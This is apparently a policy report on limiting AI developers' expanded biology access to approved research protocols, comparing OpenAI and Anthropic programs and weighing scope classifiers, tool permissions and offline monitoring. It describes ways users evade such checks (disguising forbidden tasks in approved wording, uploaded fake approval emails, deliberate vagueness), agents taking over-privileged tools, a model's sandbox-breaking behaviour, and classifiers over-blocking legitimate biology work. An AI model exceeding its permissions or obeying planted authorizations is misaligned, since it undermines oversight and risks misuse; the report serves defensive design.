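| Confirmation by the issuing body | A direct answer from the committee or agency | It asks again | The issuer may lack the time or the legal power to answer |
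| Signed digital credential | A file that software can check | The issuer marks the credential as revoked | Issuers would have to build and maintain the system |

Attestation is the easiest to start with, because the institution can see both the protocol and the staff list. The federal government relies on it too, but with stronger penalties. A false statement under the July policy can lead to up to five years without federal life sciences funding and, according to the analysis on Mondaq, possibly to liability under the False Claims Act, the main federal law against defrauding the government. An institution that misled an AI company would risk losing its contract and its access. Random checks would help make up for this weaker penalty, and the company could do them by comparing a sample of attestations with the public IBC minutes.

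DEA rules show how an approval can be confirmed with the body that issued it. A supplier must make a good-faith inquiry with the DEA or a state agency before distributing a controlled substance to someone it does not know to be registered. An AI developer is in a similar position, but no rule requires the select agent program to answer its questions. IBC approvals usually come from a committee at the researcher's own institution. By calling the committee, a developer would catch a scientist who exaggerated an approval, but not an institution willing to vouch for the exaggerated claim.

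To create a digital credential, the issuer would list the people, agents, activities and period in a file and sign it with a cryptographic key. The developer's software could then confirm who signed the file and that no one had altered it since. The developer would only need to check a list of revoked credentials, rather than contact the issuer about each user. A well-designed credential could also reveal only what the developer needs, such as permission to work on one agent, and leave out the rest of the laboratory's inventory. Otherwise, a company that collected full certificates from many laboratories would be building a list of who holds dangerous pathogens, which a thief might want more than the AI account.

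The signature would not show that the issuer had described the protocol accurately, or that the user was the person named in the credential. Software also could do little with a credential that contained two paragraphs of prose, so committees would first have to record agents and activities in standard terms. NIH's template would give every committee the same headings, but it leaves the project description as free text. Until that changes, an attestation with random checks is the most practical choice for ordinary accounts, and a developer could reserve direct confirmation for the few accounts whose unlocked capabilities carry the most risk.

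## How do AI developers tie access to a stated purpose today?

OpenAI ties biological help to a stated purpose by contract. An institution applies by describing its intended work and, if OpenAI approves the application, may use the help only for that work. Anthropic has given fewer details about its program, but press accounts describe a similar condition. Neither OpenAI's published terms nor Anthropic's program announcements mention organisms, registration numbers or protocol approvals.

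### OpenAI's Trusted Access for Biology Research

This program is for organizations that want to use OpenAI's mainline models for biological work. An organization must prove its identity, show that the person applying has authority to do so, and describe a research purpose that fits its mission. OpenAI makes the answers part of its contract with the organization, and a false answer is a material breach, a violation serious enough that the other party can usually end the contract.

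The contract lists some activities outside laboratory research, such as supervised teaching and "life-sciences diligence", which presumably means the checks investors make before buying into a biotech company. The list only gives examples, so what each customer may do depends on its own application.

The limit on the diagnostic laboratory would therefore depend on how it described its work. If it wrote that it was validating a test for one named bacterium, the contract would bind it almost as tightly as a grant for named agents within a named project. The same approval would also cover work on a second listed agent if the laboratory wrote that it develops diagnostics for infectious diseases. Most laboratories would prefer this broader wording because they would have fewer changes to report. OpenAI can reject an application that is too vague, but its published terms set no standard for how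 specific an application must be.

The terms also require the work to be "institutionally authorized" but do not define the phrase. It could mean that an IBC has approved the work, or only that a department head knows about it. If it means IBC approval, a laboratory that began an experiment without it would break its contract with OpenAI as well as its institution's rules. But OpenAI might never find out, because the terms do not require the customer to submit the approval. The terms also do not mention any software that compares requests with the application, so OpenAI relies largely on the customer to keep its promise.

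Customers must tell OpenAI when their answers go out of date, but the terms are inconsistent about which changes count. One sentence requires notice of "material changes", while the next treats a failure to report any change as a material breach. The person who signs the form also promises to report inaccuracies immediately. A cautious institution would report every change immediately.

A customer who reports a change may still use the program only for work described in the approved application, and the terms give no procedure or deadline for adding new work. By contrast, a laboratory with a select agent registration knows that it must apply for an amendment and wait for written approval.

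### Insider risk and breaches

OpenAI relies on its customers to watch their own staff. Customers must confirm that they have misconduct policies and ways to report problems, such as an anonymous channel. They must also have basic controls against insider threats, which can include regular reviews of who has access, separation of duties for people in privileged roles, and background checks "where appropriate". A named person must lead insider-threat monitoring and oversee the institution's use of the program.

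This person has some of the duties of the responsible official at a registered laboratory, but the checks on users are weaker. Everyone with access to a select agent goes through an FBI records check, while OpenAI's terms let the institution decide which of its users need a background check.

Customers have 24 hours to notify OpenAI of any violation of the terms and any suspected unauthorized access, misuse or account compromise. Read literally, the terms require the same notice when a student uses the account for a harmless project missing from the application as when a password is stolen. OpenAI could receive many trivial reports, or institutions could be discouraged from looking closely because each report might put their access at risk.

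OpenAI can respond however it considers necessary, including by suspending or ending access without a refund, demanding more documents, or setting new conditions for continued access. The terms don't describe an appeal process, whereas a laboratory that loses its select agent registration can challenge the decision. If the credentials are used in violation of the terms and a third party makes a claim over that use, the customer must also cover OpenAI's costs, unless it is a government body.

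These powers are broad enough to support the proposal. OpenAI could require IBC approval from one customer, or limit another to work on a single organism, without rewriting its standard terms. It could also change the terms for everyone by posting an update, which customers accept by continuing to use the program.

### The separate route to GPT‑Rosalind

Institutions that want OpenAI's most capable biology models have to apply for GPT‑Rosalind separately. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* describes two tiers of access, each with its own models and safeguards. The Discovery tier is for everyday scientific work, such as reviewing literature, analyzing data, interpreting protocols and planning experiments. The Research tier is for "frontier biological work" and includes the newer GPT‑6 Rosalind Research model.

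An institution approved for Discovery needs another review to move to Research. OpenAI monitors Discovery users more strictly than Research users, perhaps because it has examined them less closely. The diagnostic laboratory could probably plan its validation study on the Discovery tier. The tiers work as a coarse version of the activities field in a scope statement, since they separate ordinary from advanced work but do not distinguish between organisms or projects.

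On its request form, OpenAI asks about the research and its intended use. It also looks for a clear public benefit and a designated person accountable for safety, and it checks the applicant's government ID. Approval does not automatically extend to everyone at the institution. Under the setup instructions for large institutional accounts, the administrator keeps the model off by default and turns it on for approved users by assigning them a role that allows it. A user can have several roles, and a permission that is off in one may be on in another, so the administrator has to check them all.

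University laboratories have a route closer to the proposal. The principal investigator or another designated leader of a laboratory at a US university can apply through an academic plan. Each approval is for a single laboratory and does not extend to others on campus just because their members have university email addresses. It can, however, cover several of the laboratory's projects.

In both tiers, only authorized personnel may use the model, and only for internal work. An institution may not give outsiders access through a product or service, a rule that affects collaborations.

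OpenAI also still describes its older special access program, which selected institutions can ask about through their account representative. Before granting access, OpenAI considers the intended use and the institution's "biosafety and security controls". An IBC approval would be natural evidence of biosafety controls, but OpenAI does not say what evidence it accepts.

### Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program

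Anthropic announced its program on September 1, 2026, together with Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The two are the same model with different safeguards, so a scientist who joins the program uses that model with fewer restrictions. According to Anthropic, participants work under safeguards designed for professional research and development, and all its other safeguards stay in place. By then, it had enrolled the first participants in partnership with the US government, and only a set of US organizations could use Mythos 5.1.

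By November, the program also covered the next model. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* invites life scientists to apply and says the model is available to vetted organizations. It does not specify what evidence applicants need, how long approval lasts or how narrowly applicants must define their work. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) does not report any change in the terms of access.

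Claude Fable 5.2, the version for scientists outside the program, still blocks most biology research tasks, although Anthropic recorded about 40% fewer biology blocks in early testing than with Fable 5.1. Anthropic says the checks on its Fable models cover everything the model reads, including files and search results, so the diagnostic laboratory could ask an ordinary question and still trigger a block because of a paper it had uploaded.

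One of Anthropic's benchmarks, Terminal-Bench-Science, gives a rough idea of how much the extra access helps with scientific research tasks. Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%, a gap Anthropic attributes to tasks where Fable's safeguards intervened. The gap is small, but the test covers science in general, and a virologist would run into the safeguards much more often than the average scientist.

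Press accounts from September 2026 give more detail about the program's design. They describe two kinds of grant:

- A standard grant covers a team, which must renew it every year.
- A high-risk grant covers a single research project, needs renewal every six months and removes the blocks on life science requests.

According to the same accounts, access depends on the uses an institution has declared. Anthropic monitors the traffic offline, keeps data for 30 days and flags suspicious use to the institution's administrator.

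Anthropic's statements confirm the 30-day retention period, which is the default for all Mythos models. They also confirm that the program loosens the life science safeguards, but not that any grant removes the blocks entirely. The Mythos 5.1 announcement and the Mythos 5.2 page mention neither the two grants nor their renewal periods, so only the press accounts support those details.

If the accounts are right, the high-risk grant is the closest existing arrangement to a grant for one named project. It would also expire much sooner than a select agent certificate, which can last three years. Grants that unlock more capability are narrower in scope and shorter, which is a sensible way to apply least privilege. Anthropic's published material does not show whether the project must match an approved protocol or whether the applicant's own description is enough.

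The high-risk grant would also depend heavily on offline monitoring, because without the life science blocks, the model could answer requests outside the declared project.

### Stored traffic and who reviews it

A reviewer can look back only 30 days, so a developer that wanted to detect gradual drift would need to keep a summary of earlier work or store the traffic for longer. Some institutions would object, because their questions can reveal unpublished results. Anthropic has reasons to want the records. According to Business Standard's *Anthropic quietly sets up biology lab*, the company said in September that it had found cases where its systems could have aided biological weapons development, a claim that met some skepticism.

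Anthropic is introducing an alternative called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. Customers store their prompts and answers on cloud infrastructure they control, and automated monitoring runs on the stored data. Anthropic says that customers do any human review themselves by default. This is consistent with the press accounts of flags going to an institution's administrator, although Anthropic describes the system as a general one for business customers.

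An institution's administrator may be better than the developer at reviewing flags in one respect, because the institution has the protocol and can ask the scientist what happened. But the institution has an interest in keeping its access and avoiding embarrassment. If only the institution reviews the flags, the developer has to trust it to report its own staff.

### The more detailed rules for security work

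Anthropic has published much more about its equivalent program for cybersecurity. The *Cyber Verification Program* sets out three tiers and requires more evidence from applicants as the risk increases. For defensive work, applicants verify their identity, describe their work and, if they are organizations, confirm basic security controls. Anthropic aims to decide within two days.

The tier for authorized attack simulation requires stronger proof. An in-house team must supply evidence of its organization's security program and of its own skills, such as professional certifications or a redacted test report. It must also confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. A testing firm can qualify with an accreditation in its own name. Anthropic aims to make these decisions within two weeks, but high demand has slowed reviews.

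The highest tier is for testing critical systems such as power grids. Applicants must show that they have authority to test these systems and explain which activities the tier below does not allow. Anthropic reviews these applications with the US government and sets no target date.

Advance approval of each test plays much the same role as an approved protocol in biology, because someone other than the person doing the work has agreed to it. Anthropic asks the team to confirm that each test is approved in advance, but does not ask for a copy of every authorization. A biology program could similarly require an institution to confirm that its institutional biosafety committee approves each project before anyone uses the unlocked capability on it. This would add little paperwork, but the developer would not learn what any particular project allowed.

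Anthropic also prefers evidence it can check independently, such as an entry in a public registry, and warns that a screenshot or a LinkedIn profile usually isn't enough. Attack-simulation teams at critical infrastructure operators must provide their listing in a sector registry. In biology, the published minutes of IBC meetings come closest to such a registry, since select agent registrations are confidential.

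The limits on how many people can have access are stricter than anything in OpenAI's published biology terms. An organization can have up to 75 approved users in the attack-simulation tier and up to 25 in the highest tier. On Anthropic's developer platform, an organization that exceeds the limit loses the extra access in all its workspaces until it is back within the limit. Software can enforce this rule just by counting accounts, but a limit on purpose is harder to automate because someone or something has to judge what each request is for.

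### Comparing the biology programs

The table compares OpenAI's program for its mainline models, its separate access route for GPT‑Rosalind, and Anthropic's program. Details that come only from press accounts are labeled.

| | Trusted Access for Biology Research | GPT‑Rosalind | Life Sciences Verification Program |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | A vetted organization, which oversees its own users | Approved users at an institution or in one academic laboratory | Vetted individuals and organizations; a standard grant covers a team (press accounts) |
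| Agents | None named | None named | None named |
| Activities | Those described in the approved application | Everyday or frontier research, depending on the tier | Professional research and development; declared uses or a single project (press accounts) |
| Period | No end date in the program terms | No end date in the public guidance | One year, or six months for a high-risk grant (press accounts) |
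| Evidence required | Identity, affiliation, research purpose and insider-risk controls | Intended use, governance, an accountable person and a government ID check | Not specified in Anthropic's announcements |
| Response to a breach | Customer gives notice within 24 hours; OpenAI may suspend or end access | Institution must be able to revoke access promptly | Flags go to the institution's administrator (press accounts) |

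None of the three names agents, although a field for them would be among the easiest to add. OpenAI's contract already incorporates the customer's answers on the application form. If the form had fields for the organisms involved and the approvals covering them, those answers would also become binding, without any change to the main terms. Customers must already report changes, so they would then have to report a new organism or an expired protocol.

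The customer would have to report those changes promptly, and OpenAI would have to decide whether each new organism was acceptable. With hundreds of laboratories in the program, this could become a lot of work, as the select agent program's steady flow of amendments suggests.

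## How could a system check that a request is within scope?

A scope check would have to combine several methods, because none can recognize both the organism and the activity in every request. Simple software can match organism names and compare genetic sequences. A language model is better at judging what the user wants to do, and only a record of earlier sessions can reveal gradual drift away from the approved project. Every method makes mistakes, and because nearly all requests from vetted scientists will probably be within scope, even a small error rate could produce far more false alarms than correct ones.

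### One request from login to answer

Suppose a scientist at the diagnostic laboratory asks why the test misses some strains of the registered bacterium, and uploads the strains' genetic sequences. A system could handle her request in five steps:

1. Identify the scientist from her login and the project from the workspace she has opened. Someone with two approved projects has to choose one, because the same question may fit only one of them.
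2. Load the project's current scope statement and confirm that it names her and has not expired.
3. Run the developer's ordinary safeguard classifier. If the public could get the same answer, the model gives it and the check ends. If the request is for help with a weapon, the system refuses, whatever the scope statement allows.
4. For requests in between, identify the organism and the activity from the question, the uploaded files and the earlier conversation.
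5. Compare both with the scope statement.

The comparison can lead to four outcomes. When the organism and the activity both fit, the model answers. When either is unclear, the system asks the scientist to explain and records her reply. When the request doesn't fit but the answer would be of little use to someone planning harm, the model can answer while the system flags the exchange for a reviewer. Otherwise the system refuses or, as Anthropic does with Fable 5, passes the question to a weaker model.

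The organism in this request is within scope because the sequences match the registered bacterium. It is harder to judge whether the activity is. Explaining why the strains were missed would fit the project, but suggesting new changes that escape detection would not. The model could give either answer to the same question, so the system has to check the model's answer as well as the scientist's question.

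### Matching names and sequences

A request may refer to an organism by an old name, an abbreviation, the name of the disease it causes or a laboratory's own strain number. Taxonomy databases help match these to the right organism. The US National Center for Biotechnology Information's database gives each organism a numeric identifier, links its names to that number and places it in a tree of relationships. For example, biologists renamed *Clostridium difficile*, a common cause of hospital infections, *Clostridioides difficile* in 2016, but both names lead to the same identifier. If the scope statement stored identifiers, scientists would not have to list every synonym.

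An organism's place in the tree is a poor guide to how dangerous it is, however. Harmless laboratory strains of *E. coli* belong to the same species as strains that cause severe food poisoning. Many strains have no identifier of their own, so the software may be unable to distinguish a weakened vaccine strain from its virulent parent. Permission for a whole genus can also be too broad. *Burkholderia*, for example, contains two select agents and many unlisted species.

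A system also can't determine from a name alone why the scientist mentioned it. A diagnostic test must not react to the bacterium's close relatives, so the laboratory will mention them often, and a literature review may mention dozens of pathogens. A system that treated every unlisted name as out of scope would flag much of the laboratory's routine work.

A system can use a program such as BLAST to search reference databases for sequences similar to the one submitted. The result doesn't depend on what the user calls the sample. A long sequence is often enough to identify the species, but a short one may match many organisms equally well, and close relatives can share so much DNA that the best match is uncertain. Many questions to a general-purpose model will contain no sequence to compare.

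*Know Your Scientist* (Feldman, Feldman and Anton, 2026), a proposal for vetting users of biological AI tools, points out that similarity searches can't detect a truly novel design because the database contains nothing like it. Current software also can't reliably predict whether an unfamiliar sequence would be harmful.

These weaknesses are serious if a developer wants to recognize danger. Checking scope is easier, because the system only has to establish that a sequence belongs to an organism on a short approved list. If a sequence matches nothing, the system can treat it as unclear and ask the scientist about it. Scientists who design new proteins would be asked often, because much of what they submit would be unfamiliar.

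### A classifier that applies the scope statement

A developer could give a language model the project's scope statement along with the request and have it label the request as in scope, out of scope or unclear. The check would then depend on the project, whereas an ordinary safeguard classifier applies the same rules to everyone. The model can also use context, which a list of names can't. For example, it could recognize that a set of related bacteria is part of validating a diagnostic test, even though the scope statement lists only one organism.

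The classifier's decisions would depend heavily on the wording of the scope statement. If the activities field contained "characterize the bacterium", almost any question about the bacterium would fit. If it contained only "validate a diagnostic test", the classifier might reject a question about how to store the samples. The statement would need examples of what it includes and excludes.

Writing good rules takes time. When Anthropic revised Fable 5's biology classifier in August 2026, it spent several weeks rewriting the rules to describe harmless uses in detail, with comments from experts inside and outside the company. That was one set of rules for all users, and no developer could spend weeks on each of several hundred projects. It would have to write standard rules for common activities, such as validating a diagnostic test, and adapt them to each laboratory.

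The 85% drop in diversions after that revision does not measure the classifier's accuracy, because diversions would fall whether the classifier had become better at recognizing harmless questions or simply more permissive. The main text of Anthropic's announcement does not report how many requests the system diverted before or after the change, how many of the remaining diversions were mistakes, or how many harmful requests the classifier missed. The company checked that the new version would still "generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research content but gives no rate.

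The figure also has limited relevance to a scope check because the revision mainly helped people with everyday health questions, education and clinical tasks. A scope check would deal with the professional research that Fable 5 still diverts. The revision does show that better rules can remove many unnecessary blocks. Users had previously reported that harmless requests triggered the safeguards and that some sessions stopped mid-task, according to The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’*.

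Another weakness of this kind of classifier is that the user writes much of the text it reads. A dishonest scientist can describe a forbidden task in the language of the approved project. An uploaded file can also appear to grant permission, such as an email reporting that the committee has approved a second organism. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026), a survey of recent research, distinguishes information that can inform a decision from information that has the authority to permit an action. By that distinction, the email would be a reason to contact the institution, but only the stored scope statement, which users can't edit, could authorize the help.

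### Permissions on an AI agent's tools

A developer can also limit what a model can do by restricting its tools. Scientists may use AI agents, which are programs that let a model carry out a task with software tools. The diagnostic laboratory's agent might have tools to search the literature, read the laboratory's strain database, design parts of a test and order DNA from a supplier. The developer could make the design tool accept only sequences from the registered bacterium and leave out the ordering tool.

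Progent, one system for setting such limits, uses written policies based on tool names and inputs. *From Intent to Execution Grant* (2026) describes how a fixed procedure checks every use of a tool against the policy. Persuasive wording can't change the outcome, as it might if a language model did the checking. But the policy covers only tools, so blocking a design program achieves little if the AI agent can write a full experimental plan in its reply.

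Each permission must also be specific. Zhou and Zhang note that permission to read a document does not include permission to send it to an outside service. They also argue that a system must check permissions again as work proceeds, because an approval can end while a job is still waiting to run. If an AI agent starts a long analysis on the last day of a protocol, the first check should therefore not be enough to let it finish the following week.

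Several recent papers propose setting permissions for each task. *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (2025) recommends combining lasting limits on a role with tools that the system grants for a single step. In *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents* (2026), the system turns the user's request into a short-lived certificate that narrows which tools the AI agent can use from those it is already allowed to use. In a biology program, the scope statement could set the outer limit and each request could narrow it. A question about missed strains would give the AI agent access to the strain database for that task, but not to the DNA supplier.

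The certificate can show why the system allowed an action, but it doesn't prove that anyone later used the result for the stated purpose. It also starts from the user's own words. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) warns that a task's boundaries can be ambiguous and that a manipulated prompt may ask for broader permissions than anyone intended. The outer limit on permissions therefore has to come from a record the user doesn't control.

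AI agents do not reliably choose the least powerful tool that a task requires. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites a test of 11 AI agents across 544 scenarios, in which six of the agents chose a tool with more access than necessary in more than 30% of cases. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) notes that fixed permissions can withhold access a task needs while granting unrelated sensitive access. The paper proposes training models to use no more access than a task requires. That could reduce accidents, but a developer would still need limits outside the model for a user who deliberately asks for more access.

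In *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, Noyan (2026) tested task-based permissions on 600 invented office tasks at a fictional company with six departments. Each task was labeled with the permissions it needed out of a possible 15, such as reading a database or sending email outside the company. Compared with giving an AI agent all 15 permissions, limiting permissions by the employee's department reduced exposure, weighted by severity, by 27.9%. Adding a classifier that predicted which permissions each task needed raised the reduction to 84.4%.

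This is evidence for narrow grants, since a department's permissions resemble a grant to a vetted person and a task's permissions resemble a grant for a named project. However, 21% of the test tasks lost at least one permission they needed, which exceeds the 10% maximum Noyan had set for real use before the experiments. The 84.4% reduction in exposure is also somewhat overstated, because it includes the removal of necessary permissions. A general-purpose model, Claude Haiku 4.5, withheld a needed permission from only 11% of tasks but gave 42% of them at least one permission they did not need, compared with 23% for Noyan's classifier at the same settings.

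Biology would probably be harder. Noyan's threat model focuses on an AI agent that has gone wrong, and the classifier trusts the task description. In a biology program, the person who writes the description may be the one misusing the model. Scientific work is also less predictable than office work at a fictional company, and many laboratories would need more than 15 permissions to cover their activities.

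Permissions can also miss dangerous combinations. *ToolGuardian* (2026) tests 20 scenarios, some of which contain actions that look reasonable one at a time but are unsafe together, such as reading sensitive data and then sending something over the network. But fixed rules against combinations can also block legitimate work. When Noyan tested such rules without the classifier, they blocked between 6% and 31% of the legitimate tasks in three departments.

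### Analysis across sessions and "Know Your Scientist"

To detect drift from the approved project, a developer could record the organism and activity for each request and compare the pattern with the scope statement. One question about how the registered bacterium causes disease might be background for the diagnostic test, but 40 in a month suggest a different project.

Feldman and colleagues propose this kind of analysis as the last of three layers, or tiers, modeled on the rules banks follow to prevent money laundering. Their title refers to "know your customer", the rule that a bank must establish who its customers are. The tiers work as follows:

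- Tier I: A research institution confirms the scientist's identity and role, and vouches for the proposed use. The company or laboratory that hosts the AI tool decides which institutions to trust, and can demand more for riskier tools.
- Tier II: Software compares the sequences that the tool generates with known pathogens and hazardous functions. If a match doesn't fit the declared purpose, the host can hold the result while a person reviews it.
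- Tier III: The host looks for patterns over time that don't fit the declared purpose, such as repeated matches or unusual access. A person must review the case before the host suspends anyone.

Their example is a scientist developing an influenza vaccine. The software would flag the scientist's sequences, which would naturally resemble parts of the virus, and a reviewer would let the work continue. The same sequences would get a closer review if they came from someone who had declared a study of mitochondria, the structures that supply energy to cells.

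If a scientist declares a purpose, software can check whether a sequence fits that work, which is easier than reliably judging whether the sequence is dangerous. A mismatch between influenza and mitochondria is easy to spot because the two are so different. But if the vaccine scientist began trying to make the virus spread more easily, the sequences would still resemble influenza, and "vaccine development" might seem to explain them. A declared purpose is therefore better at revealing a change of organism than a change of activity. An approved protocol would help more if it described the planned activities in enough detail.

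Tier II would also need changes for a general-purpose model. Feldman and colleagues designed it for tools that produce sequences, but a chat model mostly produces explanations and plans, which a similarity search can't screen. They acknowledge that slow, careful misuse by someone at a genuine institution would remain hard to detect. They leave the flagging thresholds to be tuned later and let each host set its own time limits for review.

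### Hard cases

Harmless surrogate strains are the easiest of the hard cases to prepare for. When a laboratory applies, the developer can ask which surrogates it uses and add them to the scope statement. Permission for a surrogate should cover only the activities approved for the registered agent, because a scientist could otherwise use the harmless strain to practice a method that the protocol doesn't allow.

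Whether a request about a related species is within scope should depend on what the scientist wants to do. A laboratory developing a test for one pathogen has to check for false positives by comparing the test's target with the same region in related species, some of which may be select agents themselves. The scope statement could allow the laboratory to compare published sequences from any related species, but limit help with growing or altering organisms to those named in the statement.

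Questions about host biology often name only the host. If a scientist asks how human immune cells recognize bacteria, the taxonomy identifier would be the one for humans, which is not on any list of dangerous organisms. Most such questions would never reach the scope check because the public can get answers to them. For the few that do, the system should check which pathogen the answer would apply to. For example, a question about how a particular bacterium avoids an immune response is about that bacterium, even if every term in it refers to human cells.

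A request for help with a general method could fit nearly every project. If the developer withholds that help from the public because the method would be dangerous with some organisms, the system could ask the scientist which part of her protocol uses it. Her answer would link the request to an approved activity, though it could not stop her from using the method elsewhere.

Many requests won't name an organism, because people write "our strain" or "sample 14" and expect the model to follow. Often the earlier conversation will show which organism they mean. When it doesn't, a good rule would be to assume the scientist means the registered bacterium only if the help would be low-risk for any organism, and to ask otherwise. If the system always made that assumption, anyone could get around the agents field by leaving out the name.

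Vagueness can also be deliberate. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a researcher working on toxins who told the model to keep the identities of a toxin and some viral proteins vague in progress reports. A system can't limit help to named agents if it can't identify the agent, so a refusal to name it should be enough to withhold the extra help, even though a scientist may have an innocent reason for refusing, such as protecting unpublished work.

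### How many flags would be correct?

None of these sources measures how often a biological scope check would be right. Feldman and colleagues report no test of their design. Anthropic's 85% figure concerns a classifier that applies the same rules to everyone, and Noyan's results come from office tasks. To measure this, a developer would need a set of realistic requests, including borderline ones, that biologists had labeled as in or out of scope, using real scope statements.

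An invented example shows why the error rates matter. Suppose the scope check receives 20,000 requests a month from the scientists in a program, and 20 of those requests are out of scope. A detector catches 90% of the 20 and wrongly flags 1% of the in-scope requests. A second review then keeps 90% of the correct flags and dismisses 95% of the false ones.

| Stage | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are correct |
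|---|---|---|---|
| After the detector | 18 | About 200 | About 8% |
| After the second review | About 16 | About 10 | About 62% |

The detector flags more in-scope requests than out-of-scope ones because in-scope requests outnumber the others by almost 1,000 to one. It wrongly flags 1% of the in-scope requests, or about 200, and correctly flags 90% of the 20 out-of-scope requests, or 18. The second review removes most of the false flags but also some correct ones. This lowers overall detection from 90% to 81%, so the system misses about four of the 20 out-of-scope requests.

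Reducing false flags would help more than catching every out-of-scope request. If a detector caught all 20 but wrongly flagged 1% of in-scope requests, about 9% of its flags would be correct. If it caught only 18 but wrongly flagged 0.1%, about 47% would be correct. The share of correct flags also depends on how common out-of-scope requests are. If there were only two a month, fewer than one in 100 of the original detector's flags would be correct.

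People would need about 36 hours a month to do the second review if they spent ten minutes on each flag. A model could do it faster, but if it were similar to the first detector and read the same text, it might repeat the same mistakes. Dismissing 95% of the false flags would probably require new information, such as the full protocol or an explanation from the scientist.

The detection rate could also be below 90% for people planning misuse, who are the most important to catch. They have a reason to make each request look like part of the approved project, whereas a scientist who has strayed from the protocol without noticing will usually describe her work openly. A developer that tested its detector only on honest mistakes would therefore overestimate how well it stops deliberate misuse.

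Researchers don't yet agree on how to evaluate permissions for AI agents either. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* argues that tests should measure false denials, delay and the burden on users, as well as the share of attacks a system prevents. A test of scope checks in biology should do the same, and should report errors separately for organisms and activities, because a system could recognize one well and the other poorly.

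### Blocking in real time or reviewing afterwards

Real-time blocking can keep an answer from reaching the user, but it delays every request it checks. To limit the delay, a developer may have to use a smaller model and give it less of the project's history. Offline monitoring can take hours and review months of work, if records of it exist. In May 2025, Anthropic described using more powerful classifiers offline than in real time to find possible attempts to bypass its safeguards.

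False alarms also have different consequences in blocking and offline systems. In the invented example, a detector that blocked every request it flagged would stop about 200 legitimate requests a month. AI agents would be affected most, because one task can involve many requests. If each request had an independent 1% chance of being wrongly blocked, a task with 50 requests would be blocked at least once about 40% of the time. An offline system could make the same 200 mistakes without interrupting anyone, although a reviewer would be reading the work of scientists who had done nothing wrong.

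Offline monitoring can be too slow even for a large task. Anthropic's misuse report describes a user who had the Opus 5 model draft a whole grant application for research on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes the smallpox virus. The research explicitly aimed to weaken a virus, and the classifier did not block it, but Anthropic considered the knowledge equally useful for preserving or enhancing a virus's ability to evade immunity. The model drafted the application, including the central hypothesis and the experimental design, in about an hour, so even a daily review would have come too late.

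Other warning signs are visible only when someone looks at the work as a whole. Anthropic reports that sophisticated users can get help through exchanges that each look beneficial but together show clear signs of misuse. When it examined 30 days of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions, it found about 35 research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, and some had notable potential for harm. Analysts can evidently sort stored traffic into research projects, as a check for drift requires, but Anthropic doesn't report how many projects they missed or misjudged.

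The two methods can also support each other. In another case, the classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application on making a virus more transmissible. The application presented the research as civilian, but the work was to take place at a military institute. This discrepancy led Anthropic to investigate further and uncover a service used by dozens of life scientists.

Anthropic concludes from its cases that a classifier can't reliably identify intent in highly technical work, and that trusted access programs are the only safe way to offer advanced biological help. The cases support the first point more clearly than the second. Anthropic describes the people involved as working scientists and doesn't assert that they intended harm. Some worked in state-supported programs, and their institutions might have approved the research and vouched for them. In that case, a scope check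 would have let the work through.

Privacy is the main argument against storing traffic. A real-time system can discard each request immediately after checking it. But without stored traffic, requests can't be reviewed later. Anthropic reports that in one investigation it couldn't see the content of some requests because they went through a service with no data retention.

A developer could reduce the conflict by deleting the text of each request and keeping a short record of the organism's identifier, the type of activity and the result of the check. This record would reveal less about the research, and the developer could keep it long enough to detect drift over a year. However, reviewers could not correct mistakes in the labels without the original text. The developer would therefore need to keep the full text of flagged requests until the review was over.

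The choice between blocking and later review should depend on how much damage a single answer could do. Real-time blocking makes sense for requests for help altering a pathogen or working on an agent outside the scope statement, even if it wrongly refuses some requests. For lower-risk requests, such as a question about the approved bacterium that goes slightly beyond the diagnostic test, the model can answer, and offline monitoring can check for a pattern of such requests.

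## What happens when research moves beyond what was approved?

Research often changes direction, and a scientist normally asks the oversight body to amend the approved protocol and waits for a decision before starting the new work. An AI developer that tied accounts to protocols would have to decide what its model may do during the wait and how to handle scientists who never request an amendment.

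### Four kinds of drift

The diagnostic laboratory could move beyond its protocol in four ways, and the existing rules treat them differently.

| Kind of drift | Example | What the rules usually require |
|---|---|---|
| New organism | The laboratory wants its test to detect a second pathogen | An IBC amendment, and a registration amendment if the pathogen is a select agent |
| New technique | It starts using animals as well as stored samples | An amendment, and separate HHS approval for a restricted experiment |
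| New purpose | It uses the same strains to study how the bacterium causes disease | A change to the registered work objective, but perhaps no IBC amendment if the hazards stay the same |
| Unexpected result | A strain turns out to be more dangerous than anyone thought | A report, a new risk assessment or a halt, depending on the result |

A new purpose is the hardest change to notice because the organism and methods can stay the same. The scientist may not know about it. Anthropic gives the example of Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons program, which employed thousands of researchers, most of whom thought they were doing basic or defensive research.

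A researcher who follows the protocol exactly could still get an unexpected result that moves the project into a prohibited category, because the July 2026 federal policy covers work that achieves one of its seven outcomes as well as work that seeks one.

A developer can see from request records that research has moved beyond what was approved, but seldom why. Three scientists could make identical requests for help with a second pathogen when one applied for an amendment last week, another forgot to apply, and the third decided not to tell the committee. To tell these cases apart, the developer would need to know whether an application exists and whether the scientist's explanation matches what the institution knows.

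### Amendments, reports and halts

The University of Minnesota's *Amendments to IBC Applications* requires scientists to seek an amendment to change an experimental protocol, add an infectious agent or toxin, or move to a new research space. They must also report new staff and new funding. The University of Texas at Austin's *Frequently Asked Questions* requires an approved amendment even when a project starts collecting a different type of sample from its participants, so a diagnostic laboratory that switched from blood to saliva might need one.

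Universities sort changes to approved research by risk. The University of Notre Dame lets administrators approve changes of staff (other than the principal investigator), title or funding. A designated committee member can approve a new location or a new cell line with the same safety classification. All other changes go to the full committee. UMass Dartmouth requires committee review of any significant change that may increase biosafety risks or call for more containment.

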